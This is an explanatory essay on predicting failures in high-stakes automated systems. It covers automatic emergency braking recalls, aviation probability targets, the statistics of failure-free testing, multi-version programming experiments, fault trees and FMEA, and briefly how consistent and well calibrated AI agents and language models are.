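# Transparency and the Prediction of Failures in High-Stakes Automated Systems

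## What it means to predict a failure

Safety engineers try to predict how a machine will fail. This matters most for automated systems that can kill people or cause irreversible harm, such as flight controls, reactor protection, weapons and car brakes. People used to be able to read such systems because they had drawn every circuit and written every line of code. Many now contain components that a computer has fitted to data, and nobody can read those in the same way. Whether this makes failures harder to predict depends on the kind of prediction.

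Automatic emergency braking is a small, familiar example. Sensors measure the distance and speed of objects ahead, and software calculates whether a crash is imminent. The system then warns the driver, applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver brakes too gently. Almost all new cars already have such a system, and in 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, adopted a rule requiring it. The agency estimates in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* that the rule will save at least 362 lives a year.

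An automatic emergency brake can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake hard for nothing with traffic close behind. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reports that these brakes cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), which opened an investigation into about 250,000 Daimler trucks, counts 347 reports that may involve braking with no apparent obstruction, including 24 with a crash and one with a death. A manufacturer can trade misses against false stops by moving the threshold at which the software brakes. A claim that the system rarely fails therefore means little unless it specifies which kind of failure is rare.

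### Faults and failures

A failure occurs when a system does not do what it was supposed to do. A fault is a defect that can cause a failure, such as a wrong line of code, a cracked solder joint, or a misleading association learned from data. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes how one leads to the other. A fault lies dormant until some input or condition activates it and puts part of the system into a wrong internal state. A failure follows only if that wrong state reaches the output, and often it does not. For example, brake software may mistake a plastic bag for a child while the car is waiting at a red light, but the error has no effect because the car is already stopped.

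The IIHS study of clothing shows how specific an activating condition can be. The researchers drove three cars at a pedestrian dummy, varying its clothes and the road lighting. According to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), a trade-press account of the tests, the Subaru stopped short of the dummy in every run except one, in which the dummy wore reflective strips under 10 lux of lighting. The Mazda CX-5 slowed less for a dummy in white when the lighting was brighter. Few people would have predicted either result from the general idea that being visible makes a pedestrian safe.

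Failures also differ in their source. A random failure comes from wear or chance breakdown, such as when water gets into a radar connector on one car. Engineers can estimate the rate of such failures by testing many similar connectors and counting the breakdowns. A systematic failure comes from the design, so every copy fails in the same way whenever the triggering conditions recur. The Daimler truck failures appear to be systematic. NHTSA found that all three versions of one brand of brake were failing at similar rates, while another supplier's brake, on the same truck models and model years, drew significantly fewer claims. This suggests the cause is the braking system rather than the trucks, their drivers or the roads, although investigators have not yet identified a defect.

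The right remedy depends on this distinction. A second connector protects against a random failure of the first, since the two will probably not corrode on the same day, but a second copy of the same software has the same fault and will miss the same pedestrian. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when supposedly independent parts fail together from one shared cause. For design faults that recur reliably, Avižienis and colleagues therefore recommend channels designed and built by separate teams.

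Systematic faults can still be hard to reproduce. Most faults that survive in large, complex software are what Avižienis and colleagues call elusive, meaning that they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside events. A driver cannot tell a design fault with such an obscure trigger from chance. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers 475 reports of possible false braking among some 295,000 Honda vehicles. Many owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the event or called it normal operation. Honda responded that some customers possibly did not understand the system's limits.

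### Four predictions

People who ask whether a system is predictable may want any of four things:

- How often will it fail? For the brake, this means misses per thousand pedestrians in its path, or false stops per million miles.
- Under which conditions will it fail? Darkness, reflective strips and a particular angle of the sun are candidates.
- In what manner will it fail? The brake might do nothing, act late, act weakly or act with nothing ahead, and it might or might not warn the driver that something is wrong.
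- Is this particular action about to fail, now, with this figure stepping off the kerb?

It is possible to answer one of these questions well and know nothing about another. One example is the investigation into "phantom braking" in 695,000 Teslas that NHTSA closed in June 2026, which concerned cruise control and driver-assistance software, not the separate emergency brake. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) records reports on about 25,900 of these vehicles, or 3.7%. It lists the usual conditions as fast roads, sunshine and shadows on the road surface. It also describes how the cars typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds while staying in their lane, and it identifies no collisions. Nothing in the report would have let a driver know which shadow would set off the brakes.

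How a system will fail is often the easiest of the four to foresee, even when the system is complex. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the systems of large airplanes, gives the example of equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change of wind that can throw an airplane off its path near the ground. The equipment may have complex software, but it has only a few potential failures: false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. Anyone who knows what a device is for can usually write such a list, but the list doesn't show how likely each failure is or when it will happen.

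### What one failure in a billion hours means

Aviation has addressed failure frequency in more detail than most industries. The FAA classifies failure conditions by their consequences and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class. Each maximum is meant as an order of magnitude.

| Class of failure | Typical consequence | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
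| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | 1 in 1 billion |

The figure in the last row began as rough arithmetic. In the 1960s, British regulators of the Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the airplane's systems. This gave a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. They later assumed that an airplane's systems could fail catastrophically in at most a hundred ways, and divided the limit equally among them.

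The limit of one occurrence in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flying, applies to all airplanes of a type together. The FAA defines the rate as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur over the operating life of all those airplanes, divided by the total hours they will fly. A fleet of 1,000 airplanes that fly 60,000 hours each will fly 60 million hours. At the limit, the expected number of occurrences of one catastrophic condition in that fleet is 0.06, so most such fleets would retire without experiencing it. If a hundred separate conditions were all at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes would be six. The limit applies to each condition separately, and the FAA states that these values are not its goals for accident rates.

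The numbers also apply only to hazards that engineers can control statistically, which in practice means random failures of parts with known failure rates. Engineers calculate the result from those rates rather than confirming it with a billion hours of test flights. For mistakes in requirements, design or code, the FAA asks for development assurance, a disciplined process of specifying, checking and correcting. The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to flight crew errors. With narrow exceptions, it also does not accept a catastrophic condition that results from a single failure, however small the calculated probability. It counts multiple failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent.

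An hourly failure rate suits a system that works continuously. It fits an automatic brake's false stops well enough, since a car can brake without cause at any moment of driving. But the brake can miss a pedestrian only when one is in the way, so misses should be divided by the number of times the brake needed to act. Carmakers use their own scheme, called integrity levels, to set how strictly they must develop such a function.

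### Rare failures that nobody can foresee

Any such rate is an average, so it doesn't show where the failures occur. The 27% for pedestrian crashes combines roads where the brake helps a good deal with dark roads where it hardly helps.

Suppose two automatic braking systems each miss one pedestrian in a thousand. The first system's misses all involve reflective strips at night, while the second's follow no pattern that anyone has found. The first system's manufacturer can repair it, warn road crews, or test the next version on that case, but the second's can only report the failure rate. If the second system improved to one miss in ten thousand, it would fail less often, but its remaining misses would be just as unpredictable.

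In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) prefer a system that fails predictably to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That preference holds when someone can act on the prediction. A hospital, for example, can avoid using a diagnostic program on the patients it handles badly. But a driver with half a second to react cannot use a prediction based on a pedestrian's clothing, so the automatic brake that fails less often is better for that driver.

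Rabanser and colleagues tested AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser or a database. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two collections, one of simulated customer service and one of general research tasks called GAIA. They score the consistency of results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten on every task scores 0.64. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth scores 1. Both are right 90% of the time, but someone who has watched the second agent for a day can predict which task it will fail and avoid giving it that task. All the models had low consistency, including the newest.

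They also asked each agent, after each task, how confident it was. Recent models' stated confidence matches their average success rate much better than early models' did. On GAIA, however, recent models are no better than early ones at reporting higher confidence when they succeed than when they fail, and some of the newest are worse. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, its reports give the correct failure rate but can't be used to tell which tasks it failed.

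### Three kinds of transparency

Transparency here means access to usable information about how a system works, how its makers built it and how it has performed. Three kinds of information help with different predictions. The first is the design, which consists of code, circuits and requirements. An engineer can use it to trace what happens when a part breaks. The second is a learned model's computation, which is how the model gets from a given input to a given output. The third is the record, which consists of training data, test results and incidents. It helps people estimate how often the system fails and under what conditions, at least for conditions that have already arisen.

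| | Design | Learned model's computation | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reads it all, apart from sealed components of suppliers | Holds the weights, but needs research tools to interpret them | Holds the fullest version |
| Regulator | Reads what companies submit | Seldom has the weights or the staff to study them | Collects complaints and can demand company data |
| Operator | Has manuals, stated limits and warning lights | Sees outputs only | Knows its own incidents |
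| Public | Sees little unless the code is open | Can obtain the weights of openly released models | Can read complaints, recalls and investigation files |

One holder of a record can have far more of it than another. In the Tesla case, NHTSA had 1,182 complaints of its own and obtained 25,731 reports from the manufacturer after writing to request data. Even the larger figure needs careful interpretation. Complaints to the agency rose around a recall, press coverage and the opening of the investigation, so the counts partly reflect public attention. Complaints fell to 45 in 2024 and to three in the first half of 2026, after software updates in early 2022 that targeted the behaviour.

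A good record can make a system predictable even when people don't understand how it works. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Arthur Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, therefore separates the demand that military AI do what people expect from the demand that people be able to understand why it does so.

### Why holding the weights is not enough

A neural network computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. In a network that detects pedestrians, for example, the input is a camera image, represented as a grid of numbers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products, and passes the sums through a fixed function to the next layer. The last layer outputs a probability that a pedestrian is ahead. Anyone who has the weights can repeat every step exactly.

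However, the steps do not come with stated meanings. A line of ordinary code such as "brake if the time to collision is under one second" implements a written requirement, and a reviewer can compare the two. A training program produced the network's weights by adjusting millions of them, a little at a time, to reduce mistakes on a set of examples, so no weight has a written requirement to check it against. One weight commonly affects the response to many unrelated images, and the response to reflective strips depends on a great many weights at once. An engineer who reads that a certain weight equals 0.037 therefore learns nothing about how the network responds to reflective strips. The training program may be short and clear, but an engineer could understand it fully and still not know what the weights compute together.

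Commercial secrecy is a different obstacle. The FAA guidance covers cases where a company wants to modify an airplane but the original manufacturer will not release its proprietary data. The company may then have to create the safety assessment for the affected parts itself. The manufacturer has a readable analysis in these cases, and it could share that analysis voluntarily or be required to by a contract or law. With a neural network, an explanation may not exist anywhere. A regulator who obtained every weight of an emergency brake's network by court order would have the same uninterpreted numbers as the engineers who trained it.

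## How much testing alone can show

People who cannot understand how a system works can still test it by supplying inputs, checking the outputs and counting the failures. This works quickly when failures are frequent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving program, in simulation and on a track. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A short test is enough to reject such a system, but accepting a very good one is harder because the tester has to infer its safety from an absence of failures.

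### The arithmetic of a clean run

Suppose an automatic brake misses a pedestrian with probability p at each encounter, and the encounters do not influence one another. The brake gets through one encounter with probability 1 − p, and through n encounters in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p needs a run so long that a brake with a miss rate of exactly p would survive it only 5% of the time:

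(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p. The tester therefore needs about 3/p encounters without a miss for 95% confidence, and about 4.6/p for 99%.

A tester needs 3,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a brake's miss rate is below one in a thousand, and 30,000 to show that it is below one in ten thousand. If the brake misses once, the tester can continue with the same brake, but the total needed rises to about 4.7/p, where p is the miss rate limit being tested. Confidence of 95% means that a brake exactly at the limit would have a one in twenty chance of passing by luck, not that a brake that passes has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

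For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of encounters. Showing that a system meets the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one unit, or 342 years on a thousand units running at the same time.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation at NASA's Langley Research Center. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter per hour. They calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure.

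| Units on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They added that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such a system, and that observing a single failure would still give a very uncertain estimate of its failure rate.

Testing takes so long partly because a flight control computer processes ten or more inputs a second, and any of them might trigger a fault. If a program received only one input a day in use, and testers could check ten a second, reaching the same target would take only 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli thought even this was optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to work out whether each answer is right.

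### Debugging and prior belief

A tester who finds a fault will normally want it repaired, and may want the reliability estimate to reflect the improvement. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures and extend it to estimate how reliable the repaired program now is.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that further testing brings diminishing gains in reliability. Between the 40th and 130th failures of one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 seconds, but the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds. Testing first finds the faults that cause failures most often, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In data on large IBM systems, about a third of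 the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Butler and Finelli took six programs from an earlier experiment and assumed that the improvement seen over the first few repairs would continue indefinitely. They then estimated how long it would take to find the last fault that had to be fixed before each program met their target. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

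A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the earlier record gives no limit on how bad that fault might be. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, regards this as the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software. The cautious course is to treat a repaired program as new and count only failure-free running since the last repair, so a tester who needs 3/p clean trials has to start again.

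Engineers do not usually start from ignorance, of course. They know who built a system, and by what methods. Bayesian statistics can combine such prior beliefs with test results, and Littlewood and Strigini worked out how far this helps. They began with an observer who considers every failure rate equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, this observer should put the chance of a further t hours without failure at

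t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and about a one in a thousand chance of running for another million.

They then considered an observer with better-informed beliefs, who wants to conclude after 1,000 hours without a failure that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. The observer must have put that chance at 46% before the test in one of their examples, and at 49.9% in another. The test adds almost no confidence in either case, so nearly all of it has to come from other sources.

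A developer's track record is one possible source of evidence. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the observer knows nothing else about it, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that the next system falls short. That is a poor basis for claiming a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The calculation also assumes that the first eight systems are known to have met the target.

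Engineers may still be able to build software this reliable. Littlewood points out that recent airliners had flown safely enough to bear out the claims engineers made before the planes entered service, but equally competent engineers had been wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket. The limit is on what people can establish in advance, which is why aviation regulators rely on development assurance for software. Littlewood and Strigini were unhappy with that solution because good practice falls far short of demonstrating the number that the whole airplane's safety analysis relies on.

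### When the numbers are within reach

Many critical systems have less demanding targets. A reactor protection system acts only when something has already gone wrong in the plant, so its target is a probability of failure per demand. According to Littlewood, the builders of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England originally wanted their protection software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts judged that the evidence supported only one in 1,000, and a reassessment of the whole plant's safety showed that this was enough. Supporting the weaker claim at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and the stronger claim takes about 46,000. Both are feasible, and engineers ran extensive statistical tests on the Sizewell software after it was licensed.

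Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers should measure software reliability wherever they can, because leaving it out distorts other decisions. He uses a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failure rates of parts into a rate for the whole system. In his example, the system fails if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails. The backup fails at a rate of one in 100, and the third part at one in 100,000. Analysts often enter an implausibly low failure rate for software, which makes the third part look like the weak point. But if the evidence supports only one in 100 for the program, the program and its backup fail together at a rate of one in 10,000. That is ten times the third part's rate, so the money should go to the program and its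 backup.

Ashmore also thinks that the necessary tests have become practical for many small programs. About 4.6 million tests without a failure support a claim, at 99% confidence, that a program fails no more than once in a million runs. A computer can run that many quickly if it can also check the answers. Some programs can be tested on every possible input, which removes the need for statistics. A control program that takes three whole numbers from 0 to 255 and three on/off settings has 134 million possible inputs. He estimates that a modest 32-core machine could try them all within a day.

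Ashmore's argument leaves Butler and Finelli's case largely intact. He identifies real-time software and software whose internal state the tester does not know as hard cases, and he accepts that 4.6 million hours of testing is barely plausible. Exhaustive testing is also impossible for a system that reads camera images, because even a grey image of ten by ten pixels, far too small to show a pedestrian clearly, can take more than 10²⁴⁰ different values.

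### Several versions of one program

The usual protection against design faults is to have separate teams build separate channels, as Avižienis and colleagues recommend. For example, three teams might each write a version of the same program, and the system would follow the majority. If each version fails on a fraction p of inputs, say one in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about 3p² of inputs, or three in a trillion. Modest testing of each version would then support a claim of very high reliability for the three together.

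Butler and Finelli calculated that three such versions, running once a second, would fail at a rate of about one in 100 million per hour if their errors were independent. Without that assumption, the rate could be anything from zero to about one in 100 per hour.

Testing cannot readily establish independence either. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the actual rate were once in ten million hours, a tester could run the system for a century and most likely see no joint failures. That result would look like proof of independence, even though the true joint failure rate was a thousand times the calculated one.

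Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, examined the assumption in less reliable programs, whose joint failures are common enough to count. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program from one specification and told them not to discuss the work with one another. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student's version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

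Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

The shared faults were subtle. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees. More than one student handled only one of these cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson had found at that stage involved programs from both universities, so using students from different universities did not prevent shared faults.

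Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separate teams produce versions with related failures because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

Knight and Leveson acknowledged the experiment's limits. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, the programmers were students, and there was only one task. They concluded that the gain from multiple versions may be smaller than the theory predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the technique attacked the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. Other experiments supported their conclusion, however. Littlewood and Strigini summarise them as finding that diverse versions improve reliability by much less than independence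 would imply.

Cost used to be the other obstacle to voting among several versions of a program. Language models have made extra versions cheap to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people experimenting with the idea again. But lowering the cost does not make the versions' errors independent.

### Driving to a conclusion

Driverless cars brought the arithmetic to public attention. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, used as its benchmark the 2013 death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or 32,719 deaths in all. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5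 years to do this. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes that the fleet kills nobody. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars must drive if some deaths occur. The relative uncertainty of a failure count shrinks with the square root of the count, so estimating the death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. Demonstrating an improvement over human drivers would take even more miles.

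| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, with no failures on test | 275 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The failure rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 65 million miles |

The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of that size. For a 5% improvement in the death rate, the requirement rises to 215 billion miles, because a smaller difference in safety between two systems is harder to detect.

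Such counts can show more now that large commercial fleets are operating. Waymo had passed 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites studies of far fewer miles that found lower rates of injury crashes than human drivers have. Deaths remain hard to compare because human drivers would cause only about two in 200 million miles. The evidence also came largely from carrying passengers on public roads, so it could not have informed the original decision to allow the cars there.

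### What learned systems change

The formulas assume that each trial is an independent random sample from the conditions of actual use, and that the system tested is the one people will use. These assumptions were already fragile for ordinary software, and they are more fragile for learned systems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this in several ways. It tested 18 language models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

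Test inputs have to resemble the inputs in use and occur in similar proportions. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system could be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the data a learned model receives in use and the data in its training or tests. An engineer can often tell from ordinary code whether a change of setting affects a calculation, but cannot tell from a network's weights whether snow on the ground affects the network's answer. Test questions for language models can also end up in the training data, so a model may have been trained on the answers. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their questions private to prevent this.

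Test results also apply only if the system stays the same. A repair to ordinary software changes certain lines, and a reviewer can see which ones. Retraining can shift millions of weights at once, so there is even more reason to follow Littlewood's advice and treat the result as a new program. Customers may not control when a model changes. During the work on *Humanity's First Exam*, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to a successor. Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the version. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasons before answering, its score on their strictest measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1%.

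Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Conventional testing also assumes that systematic failures recur, so one try per question is enough. With a language model, one success doesn't rule out a later failure on the same question. The 3/p formula still applies, because p can include both the chance of a hard question and the chance of an unlucky answer.

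Kelly and colleagues measured the difference by asking each question six times. They grouped the questions into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that changed names, order or layout. If a model gets five of six runs right, its single-try accuracy on that question is 83%, but the chance that four runs picked at random from the six are all correct is only one in three. The strictest measure requires sixteen correct runs, four on each of the four questions in a family.

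| Model | Right on a single try | Right four times on one question | Right four times on every question in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The first and third models are less than seven points apart on a single try and more than 29 apart on the strictest measure. Some of the drop in scores between the two measures is arithmetic, because any imperfect system is more likely to fail at least once in sixteen attempts than in one. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only on some runs.

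Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. People working alone and without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly. They did not try the variants or repeat the test.

The pattern of failures matters more for prediction than the totals. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on the strictest measure, close to the 77.4% expected if failures on the four questions in a family were unrelated. Among the twelve best models, most families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions. Knowing that a model answered one question correctly therefore adds little to what its average score already predicts about the next variant.

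Human intuition was also a poor guide to where the models would fail. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models struggled with counting objects, one of the easiest tasks for people. A tester who focuses on questions that look difficult may therefore miss the ones the models get wrong.

Different models tended to fail on the same question. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one. It drew 78 wrong answers in 108 runs, while the other three questions together drew 11 wrong answers. A vote among the models would have gone wrong much as a vote among the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students would, even though the models came from three competing companies.

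### Reasons to trust untested inputs

Engineers in older fields avoid much of this arithmetic because each of their tests covers more than one case. A bridge that holds 80 tonnes will hold 40, since the same physics governs both loads. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software generally lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high, so engineers can't establish a safety margin by overloading it in a test.

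Knowing how a program works can restore some of the connection between one case and another. Anyone who reads the rule "brake if the time to collision is under one second" can see that 0.4 and 0.5 seconds lead to the same branch of the program, so a test at one value is good evidence about the other. Ashmore's exhaustive test also depends on such knowledge. To conclude that 134 million tests cover every case, the tester has to know that the program takes only those six inputs and keeps no memory of earlier ones.

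In Littlewood's account of reactor protection, this kind of knowledge changes the failure rate that engineers can claim. Suppose tests show that a complex main system fails at most once in 10,000 demands. Its backup is simple enough that engineers can try to prove it correct, and they estimate a one in 100 chance that it contains any fault. Littlewood assumes the worst case, in which any such fault would disable the backup whenever the main system fails. If the presence of a fault in the backup is independent of failures of the main system, the two fail together at most once in a million demands. Testing alone would require 4.6 million demands without a failure to support that claim at 99% confidence.

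The assumption is easier to believe than the assumption that two complex programs fail independently, because it concerns whether the backup has any fault, not which inputs make it fail. The figure of one in 100 is still a judgement, because a proof can contain mistakes and applies to a formal description of the reactor, which may not match the real one.

For a network that detects pedestrians, the equivalent evidence would show that it finds the pedestrian in a new image by the same computation that worked on the test images. Test scores cannot show this, because a network that responds to the shape of a person and one that responds to the zebra crossing underneath could earn the same score if every pedestrian in the test was on a crossing.

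## Tracing failures through a known design

Engineers who can read a system's drawings and code can work out before testing what would happen if a certain part broke, or what would have to go wrong to cause a certain accident. The main methods are failure modes and effects analysis, fault trees, and a newer method called STPA.

### From a broken part to its consequences

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of parts. The US military published a procedure for it in 1949, and the steps have changed little since. Engineers list the ways each part can fail. They trace what each failure does to neighbouring parts and then to the whole system, and they note how anyone would find out. Then they rate how severe and how likely each failure is, and change the design where the combination is unacceptable. A few lines for an automatic emergency brake might look like this:

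| Part | How it fails | Effect on the car | How anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar connector | Water gets in and the signal stops | The brake relies on the camera alone | Warning light |
| Camera | Dirt covers the lens | The brake relies on the radar alone | Software detects a blocked image |
| Wheel-speed sensor | Reads too high | The car may brake too early | Reading differs from the other wheels |
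| Brake computer | Output stuck at "off" | No emergency braking | Self-test when the car starts |

The last column matters because drivers who have come to rely on a brake can be hurt if it stops working without alerting them. If a warning lamp lights when the brake stops working, they are about as safe as in an older car.

Engineers using FMEA usually consider one failure at a time. The first row of the table looks tolerable because the camera still works, and the second because the radar does. Neither row covers what happens when the car loses both on a wet, muddy road.

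### From an accident back to its causes

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction and handles combinations. An engineer puts one unwanted event at the top, such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian", and works down through its possible causes to events with known or estimated probabilities. Gates join the events. The event above an OR gate occurs if any one of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. For two events with probabilities a and b, the calculations are:

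OR: 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which is very close to a + b when both are small

AND: a × b, if the events are independent

Suppose a car has a camera channel and a radar channel, and brakes if either one detects a pedestrian. In a million encounters, the camera channel misses 100 pedestrians because of dirt or broken wiring and 900 because its software fails to recognise them. An OR gate adds these to make 1,000, or one in a thousand. The radar channel misses one in a thousand as well. An AND gate joins the two channels, so both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. The brake computer also fails once in a million encounters and the hydraulics twice. A final OR gate gives a total of four failures to brake per million encounters. (All these numbers are invented.)

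Engineers also use the tree to list cut sets, which are sets of events that together are enough to cause the top event. This tree has three: the computer alone, the hydraulics alone, and the two channels together. A cut set with one member is a single point of failure, and an engineer can spot it without knowing any probabilities. The FAA generally refuses to accept a single point of failure for a catastrophic condition.

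If either channel can trigger the brakes, either can trigger them wrongly, so a fault tree for false stops joins the two channels with an OR gate. Adding the second channel therefore roughly doubles the false stops, though it also makes misses much rarer.

### What one shared cause does to the total

The one-in-a-million figure for both channels failing assumes that they fail independently. But heavy spray can blind a camera and weaken a radar signal, and one blown fuse can disable both. Engineers often account for this with a beta factor, the share of each channel's failures caused by something that affects both. Common values for hardware range from 1% to 10%.

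With a beta factor of 5%, shared causes produce 50 of each channel's 1,000 misses per million encounters, and both channels miss together on those 50. The other 950 misses per channel are independent, so they coincide 0.9 times per million encounters.

| Cause of the failure to brake | Per million encounters, no shared causes | Per million encounters, 5% shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels miss, for separate reasons | 1 | 0.9 |
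| Both channels miss, for a shared reason | 0 | 50 |
| Brake computer fails | 1 | 1 |
| Hydraulics fail | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 53.9 |

The total rises more than thirteenfold, and the shared cause produces 93% of it. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would remove less than one failure per million. Reducing the shared fraction from 5% to 1% would lower the total to about 14. An engineer who sees this result should look for what the sensors have in common instead of buying better ones.

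The beta factor is usually the least certain number in the tree. It would be close to 100% for two copies of one program, and even separately written programs can share faults, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

Leveson later became a leading critic of these methods. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes an airliner battery whose manufacturer calculated that its cells would vent gas once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The airplane had a system for clearing smoke, but the battery malfunction that caused the smoke also shut down the unit that powered the system's valves.

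### Accidents in which nothing breaks

FMEA and fault trees were developed for machines in which most accidents happen because a part fails. Leveson and Thomas argue that both methods assume that parts behave the same alone as in the whole system, that events follow one another in direct chains, and that feedback loops do not matter. These assumptions are close to true for a pump and a valve, but often false where software controls many parts at once. When they are false, an accident can happen even if every part meets its requirements.

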